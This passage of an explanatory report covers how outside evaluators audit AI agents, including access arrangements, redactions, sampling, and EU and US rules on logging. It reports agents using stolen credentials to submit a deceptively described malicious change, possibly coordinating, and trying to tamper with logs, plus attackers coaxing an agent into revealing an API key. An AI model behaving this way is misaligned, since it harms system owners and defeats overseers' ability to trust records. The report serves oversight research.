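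### How reliable the AI readers were

Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, did most of the transcript analysis and half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" in a post on X because it depended so heavily on AI. The models that classified and summarised the transcripts were about as capable as the agents under investigation. The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident.

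In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-looking description. An AI's summary of the transcript didn't make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and the investigators judged the summary substantially misleading. When they asked a second AI to review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

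The investigators found no clear lies in either account and no specific evidence that the AI readers had deliberately played down the deception. But an auditor relying on such summaries would have underestimated what the agent did, and asking a similar model for a second opinion made the error worse. The AI readers that Dai and colleagues tested had similar weaknesses.

The problem is harder when the evidence is spread over many runs. Greenblatt thinks researchers don't yet have good ways to understand what large groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve. A summary of each transcript can be accurate and still miss that two agents were working together. According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings, the agents also tried to tamper with logs, so the investigators had reason to doubt both the readers and some of the text.

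Auditors can reduce these risks by using a model from a different developer, reading a random selection of the original passages themselves, and planting transcripts with known misconduct to measure how many the AI reader catches. Ordinary code should handle every check it can, such as matching refunds to approvals, leaving the AI reader only questions such as whether the agent misled a customer.

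In late July, a month before the report, METR published a description of the access a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, and run every model involved to try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to be able to run AI classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and training again to see whether the behaviour changes. In the six-day investigation, investigators received many transcripts but could not run the main model, and the scope excluded what had happened in training.

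### Working inside the developer

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to the editor Kanehiro Akinai (2026), six METR staff received company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team.

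OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's. It signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Transluce, one of the assessors, also states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

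Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests over six weeks from early December. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and read raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, safety documentation and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer agreement, under which a team of six will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them.

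| Arrangement | What the evaluators can examine | Conditions on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' best internal models and non-public information | No veto on the public report; companies could remove their own information or leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact; the report had to note any redaction important to its conclusions |
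| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on unreleased models |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo can publicly explain its conditions and limitations |

More access doesn't help much if nobody has specified what the evaluator should verify. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control.

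### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An auditor who works for several competing developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Thieves can also target an auditor's own systems. METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one of them, in March, attackers found a researcher's online app whose login check had failed. They asked an AI agent running there for its API key, the password that gives software access to a model, and used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much model time that the extra use didn't stand out.

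The key worked only for public models. The second incident came closer to a serious leak. In May, while attackers were probing METR's public services, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes the attackers never discovered it, but anyone who found it could have read the data. METR classes companies' hidden chains of thought and access to unreleased models as sensitive, and details of model designs and internal incidents as highly sensitive. It has since separated its public services from its internal ones and hired a head of security.

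These incidents are a stronger reason to keep sensitive data on the developer's premises than to refuse auditors access. Casper and colleagues suggest three types of safeguard: interfaces that let auditors analyse a model without copying it, secure rooms for research, and legal duties of confidentiality like those in other audited industries. Evaluators who use company hardware in the company's offices leave with little sensitive data. But the company controls the machines, so it may be able to see which files the evaluators open and which suspicions they are pursuing.

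### What redactions hide

Confidentiality can limit what auditors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

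A reader of that assessment knows that hidden evidence exists and roughly what it concerns, but still has to trust METR's interpretation of it. That trust matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't fully judge that disagreement without the private data.

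The number of redactions is a poor guide to an audit's quality. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published two weeks earlier under much stricter terms. Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. The three METR reviewers, who called their work relatively lightweight, had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less confidential evidence to remove. METR received far more information for the later assessment, but a smaller share of it was made public.

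A redaction statement is most useful when it also describes the auditor's access and identifies which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. Sometimes another body can read the full version. For example, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee. This is better than letting the team under assessment make the final decision, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

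### Who chooses the sample

An auditor with limited time examines a sample, and whoever chooses it can influence the result. Suppose the retailer's agent made 1,000 refunds above €500 in March and 10 of them lacked a valid approval. If the auditor picks 100 at random, the probability of missing all 10 is

C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 0.35

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 300 random refunds, the probability falls to about 0.03. If the retailer picks the refunds, it can leave out all 10 violations however large the sample is, up to 990. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from the payment provider's list, and only after the retailer has committed to its own records, so that it can't repair the selected ones.

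Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the period covered by the Hugging Face investigation. A week around the attack is a reasonable place to start, and the investigators examined a great deal of what happened in it. But the findings cover only that week, so they can't establish how often agents had behaved similarly before or whether the week was typical.

OpenAI decides whether to grant each of Transluce's requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This lets readers see refusals, but it doesn't help with evidence the evaluators never knew existed. They therefore also need an inventory of the company's models, evaluations and data before they decide what to request.

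### Access to real users' memories

All of these arrangements concern models and the agents that companies use or test internally. Transluce's published terms cover models, evaluations, transcripts and safety documents, but they don't mention customers' conversations, profiles or saved memories. That may be sensible for a study of deception in OpenAI's tests, but it leaves open who could check how a product's memory affects its users.

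Users' privacy is a stronger objection here than trade secrets, because the information belongs to people who never agreed to an audit. Auditors can build up test accounts or ask users to donate their data, as in the studies of ChatGPT described earlier, but neither method gives them a random sample of real accounts. The law determines whether they can demand more access.

One compromise is for the auditor to write a query and the operator to run it. For March's refunds, the query could search the notes the agent retrieved before each payment and return only the references of payments where a note mentions an approval. The auditor would compare these with the approval system's history and ask to read the notes only where the two disagree. Most customers' information would stay in the retailer's systems.

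The auditor still needs assurance that the retailer ran the right program on the complete data store. Attestation and a commitment made on the day of each refund can help provide it. The output also needs limits, because a query that matches only one customer reveals that customer's information even if it returns only a count.

Queries about the meaning of free text need a model to interpret it, and the model will make mistakes, as GPT-4o did when Dash and colleagues used it to label ChatGPT memories. The auditor could measure the error rate by reading a small random sample of the notes under supervision, with names and addresses removed. The sample should include notes the model didn't flag, since reading only flagged notes would reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

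## What laws and standards require to be recorded and disclosed

An auditor can have the retailer search the notes its agent retrieved in March only if the retailer has kept them. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on AI logs, but its articles on logging don't mention saved memories, user profiles or working context. Most other laws on AI audits concern either very large platforms or the developers of the most advanced models.

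### Which systems the EU logging duty covers

The AI Act requires logs only from high-risk systems, which it defines in two annexes. Annex III lists uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Refunding online purchases isn't on either list, so the Act probably doesn't require logs from the retailer's agent. If the retailer also used the agent to decide which customers could pay in instalments, that could count as credit assessment and make logs mandatory.

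The duty has not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could therefore put an agent into service in November 2027 and have no logging duty until its design changed significantly. Months of new memories might change the agent's decisions considerably, but they probably wouldn't count as a design change.

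### What the log must contain

The logging duty is short. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, the log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
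- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The article lists minimum fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The refund log lacks two similar facts, which are the record the agent consulted and the person who approved the outcome. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events to record.

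The duty could cover saved memories, depending on that analysis. If a provider has identified outdated memories as a possible cause of harm, retrieving a memory is an event relevant to risk. A provider that has never considered the problem might log no retrievals and believe it complies. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### The €620 refund under the EU duty

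Suppose the duty did apply to the retailer's agent. The risks in the first purpose are risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paying €620 without a manager's approval costs the retailer money but doesn't obviously threaten any of these. The retailer might still need to log payments to monitor the agent, particularly if the instructions that came with the system recommend it.

| Fact about order 4471 | Does the duty put it in the log? | What the auditor can't establish without it |
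|---|---|---|
| Amount, order number and time of payment | Probably, if monitoring covers payments | Whether the rule on refunds above €500 applies |
| Version of the refund policy | Not expressly | Which threshold was in force |
| The manager's approval on Monday | Only if the provider treats approvals as relevant events | Whether anyone approved the refund |
| Any withdrawal on Tuesday | Only if the agent's system checks for one and logs the answer | Whether the approval still stood on Wednesday |
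| The agent's note and working context | Only if the provider treats memory as relevant | Why the agent paid |
| An independent list of payments | No | Whether the log omits other refunds |

The duty concerns logs that the AI system generates itself, so it probably doesn't cover the dated history of approvals and withdrawals, which belongs to a separate approval system. The auditor needs that history to decide whether the system complied. The retailer could therefore meet the duty while its auditor still had to return "undecidable".

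This is not necessarily a flaw in the law, because Article 12 supports the supervision of systems that could harm people, and a firm's internal spending limit is mostly the firm's own concern. However, when a retailer tells its customers or bank that its logs comply with the AI Act, they learn very little about whether anyone could check its refunds.

### How long logs last

The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, which use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page gives the same minimum for providers. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services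 law requires.

If the retailer rents its agent as a hosted service, the vendor may hold the detailed log while the retailer has only a summary. Each has to keep only the logs "under their control". The minimum retention period applies to logs, and a memory store isn't obviously a log. The agent could overwrite its note about order 4471 the day after the refund without breaching the retention rule, unless the system had logged the note's contents.

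Six months is also short compared with the time available for enforcement. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, can impose penalties for up to five years after an infringement ends. An operator that kept its logs only for the minimum period could delete the log of a March decision in September and face an investigation four years later. It could argue that six months suited the system's purpose, but a regulator might disagree if complaints typically take longer to arrive.

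### Which authorities can see the records

The Act gives access mainly to public authorities:

| Authority | What it can obtain | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | Logs under the provider's control | A reasoned request |
| Market surveillance authorities | Documentation and the data used to train, validate and test the system | Only as far as their tasks require |
| Market surveillance authorities | Source code | The code is necessary to assess conformity, and checks based on other material have proved insufficient or run out |
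| Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Information and documentation held under the Act | Necessary for their work, and normally through the market surveillance authority |
| AI Office | All of the market surveillance powers, plus access to systems, explanations and inspections | Only for systems within its remit |

The rule on logs comes from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* page, and the rules on data and source code come from the European Commission's *Article 74* page. The list of data sets covers material from the system's development but doesn't expressly include memories that build up during use.

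The July amendment goes further for systems that the AI Office supervises. With some exceptions, these are systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the retailer's agent runs on another company's model, a national authority would supervise it instead.

Within its remit, the AI Office can order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. An order could cover more than logs, including user profiles, saved memories, the exact context behind an action, and deletion records, which ordinary logs may lack. But it can't recover a memory that the company deleted before the order arrived. The AI Office can also enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. A company that gives it incomplete information risks a fine,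 which is useful because auditors often can't tell from the records that something is missing.

The Commission can request documentation about a general-purpose model from its provider, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance, under the power reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. An auditor hired by the retailer, its bank or a customer has none of these powers and has to obtain access by contract.

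### Audits of very large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for annual audits by private auditors, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. The auditors' reports go to the European Commission and can lead to enforcement.

The law is much less specific about what counts as enough evidence. Solarova and colleagues explain that the detailed audit rules require, in general terms, that evidence be reliable, relevant and sufficient to support reasonable conclusions. The Commission judges each case individually. Solarova and colleagues argue that this leaves auditors free to interpret the same duty very differently, though they accept that rigid requirements might not suit every platform or keep up with changing algorithms.

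The first auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial statements. It offers them five main techniques, which would apply to the refund as follows:

- **Inspection:** reading the agent's log and the refund policy
- **Observation:** watching a manager approve a refund
- **Inquiry:** interviewing the staff who run the agent
- **Confirmation:** asking the bank whether it transferred €620
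- **Re-performance:** matching the refunds to the approvals again

Confirmation is the closest to using a second writer, because the evidence comes directly from a third party. Observation and inquiry are weaker for an agent with memory, because its next memory could change its behaviour without anyone altering a control. Solarova and colleagues point out that these techniques come from financial auditing, where a control that works today will usually work tomorrow.

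Under Article 40 of the same law, the Commission and the national regulator can require a platform to explain how its recommender system works and to provide the data they need to check compliance. Vetted researchers can also request data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on minors or elections. They can't request it only to settle one person's complaint about one recommendation.

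Platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. However, the law imposes no general duty to log the profile used for each recommendation, so auditors with a right to "all relevant data" may be able to get a user's current profile but not the version used to recommend a video last year.

### American audit laws and voluntary commitments

Three US states passed laws on outside AI auditors in 2026, but only one requires audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to those in Illinois and California, so it is well informed but not neutral.

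| State | What the law does | What it covers on access and records |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits | Access to, retention of and publication of audit results |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Has a state agency convene groups to write standards for auditors, and creates a compulsory register of AI auditors | Leaves procedures to the new standards |
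| Virginia (HB 797) | Has a state commission study how to license auditors | Nothing yet; legislators may consider a bill in early 2027 |

The Illinois law also requires developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, update it every year and report on new models before deploying them. An audit under this law would help establish whether a developer followed its framework, but it wouldn't normally examine one customer's memory or one company's refunds. The rules on what an auditor can see, which are separate from the rules on who can see the results, determine whether the auditor can read the transcripts and internal records behind a developer's claims.

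According to the Coalition, only people and companies on California's register may offer or carry out an AI audit. If the definition of an audit is broad enough, this rule could cover the person checking the retailer's refunds. Registration might deter unqualified auditors, but it doesn't give registered auditors access to any records.

At the federal level, some AI companies have voluntarily committed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These commitments give auditors no legal power to demand a transcript or a memory store, so each auditor's access will depend on its agreement with the company.

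### Standards for logs

Technical standards could fill some of the gaps in the EU duty. The European Commission has requested harmonised standards on several subjects, including logging, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that follows such a standard can benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the international technical specification and prEN 18229-1 as the European layer that connects it to the AI Act. Smith reported in June that neither was final. Voting on the previous draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), ended in February, and the standard had since reached its final draft, the last stage before publication. StandICT.eu's *Artificial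 intelligence* page describes the international standard as providing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system.

The European text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. It has clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, storing and protecting the logs, and privacy. Its headings group events by purpose, including hazardous situations, substantial modifications and monitoring by deployers, but none mentions memory, user profiles or an agent's context. The German engineering association VDE explains that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as changes to its data or performance, from changes in its users or environment. A provider could reasonably treat a rewritten memory as a change to data, but would first have to recognise the change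 as relevant to risk.

Comments on this gap may come too late for the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the formal vote. The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. Skipping the vote gets a standard to companies sooner, and they need it before December 2027, but the committee could take years to address an objection about agent memory.

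### Standards for documentation and identity

American and internet standards address the problem differently. Zhao examined drafts current in September 2026, including NIST AI 300-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and AIMS, an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on agent identity.

NIST's draft covers documenting data sets and models and leaves complete systems to future work. If the retailer documented its agent this way, an auditor could learn about the model but not about the approval step, the memory system or the harness. Zhao recommends that the run's records also identify the tool definitions and the version of each control, so that an auditor can compare the agent that ran with the documented one.

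AIMS comes closer to requiring what an auditor of the refund needs. It covers how an agent proves its identity and obtains permission, and it requires tamper-evident audit records that let someone reconstruct the agent's behaviour and authorisation. It also distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's own interface from a permission issued by an authorization server. But its seven minimum fields include only the requested action, not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met this minimum could record that the agent requested a refund but omit the order number and the €620, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the rule on large refunds applied. Zhao contrasts this with the advice of OWASP, a software security organisation, that developers log those arguments.

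| Document | Latest reported status | Main subject | Gap for order 4471 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, June 2026 | Logging events in AI systems | The choice of events depends on risk management |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft out for comment, May 2026 | Logging for the EU AI Act | No heading for memory or context |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft, September 2026 | Documentation of data sets and models | Leaves out the harness and approval step |
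| AIMS | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Agent identity and authorisation | Minimum fields omit the order and amount |

None of these drafts creates a legal duty by itself, but the retailer could require its suppliers by contract to follow one. The retailer would then have to add any fields from the minimal refund entry that the draft leaves out. AIMS lets each organisation set its own policy and compliance criteria, which is sensible for a general standard because the Internet Engineering Task Force can't know details such as the retailer's refund limit.

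There is broad agreement that AI agents should be auditable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) includes auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents' risks, but it finds that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

### Evidence that data protection law limits

Adding more fields brings the retailer into conflict with data protection law. The GDPR allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for that purpose. Much of the personal data in a saved working context is irrelevant to the refund rule.

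The conflict is smaller for many audits because they don't need the full context. An auditor can decide compliance from the minimal entry for order 4471 without any of that text, so the retailer can justify keeping the entry more easily than the context. Finding out why an agent broke a rule is a separate purpose, which may justify keeping the context for a shorter time or only for payments above €500. The encrypted stores and keyed hashes described earlier reduce the harm from keeping records, but the retailer still needs a reason to keep those records.

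Erasure is harder. Suppose the customer asks the retailer to delete everything its agent remembers about order 4471, including the note that led to the payment. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances, but there are exceptions, including when an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims.

The AI Act doesn't fully settle how its retention rules interact with the GDPR's right to erasure. The Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the right to erasure doesn't apply where another law requires the data to be kept. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That is reasonable for high-risk systems, but the retailer's agent probably isn't one, so the retailer can't rely on the Act's minimum. It might instead rely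 on an ongoing dispute over the €620. Accounting law may require it to keep the payment record, though probably not the agent's note.

The retailer can treat the memory and the evidence separately. It would delete the note from the store the agent searches, so that the note can't influence another action, and record when it did so. It would keep a restricted copy only while it has a legal reason to. If it deletes both copies, the dated approval history can still establish whether the refund complied, but the auditor may never learn why the agent paid.

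The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict in *Rijkeboer* (2009). A Dutch city had kept a resident's personal data but, after one year, deleted the records of who had received it. The court held that a one-year limit didn't strike a fair balance if the city kept the underlying data much longer, unless keeping the disclosure records longer would be an excessive burden. The ruling concerned an earlier law and a person's right to access their own data, not audits, but its reasoning supports keeping a memory's history for longer than a few months if the memory itself lasts for years.

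Logs also contain data about employees. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know who had looked at his account data. The court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted it, but not normally their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. The retailer might therefore tell a customer when a manager approved a refund without naming the manager. Its auditor would still check the manager's account and authority.

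The retailer would need a separate justification for giving that auditor the records. Unlike a platform under the Digital Services Act, it has no legal duty to open its data to its auditors. It would have to show, for example, that its interest in checking refunds outweighs the effect on customers, and it would have to limit what the auditor may do with the data. The European Union's July amendment also limits the AI Office, which may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a customer suing over a refund can't count on obtaining it.

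Operators may also refuse access by citing trade secrets or other people's data. The court addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which a woman was denied a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. She was entitled to an explanation of how the credit-checking company had actually used her data to reach the result. If the company believed the explanation would reveal protected information, it had to give that information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.
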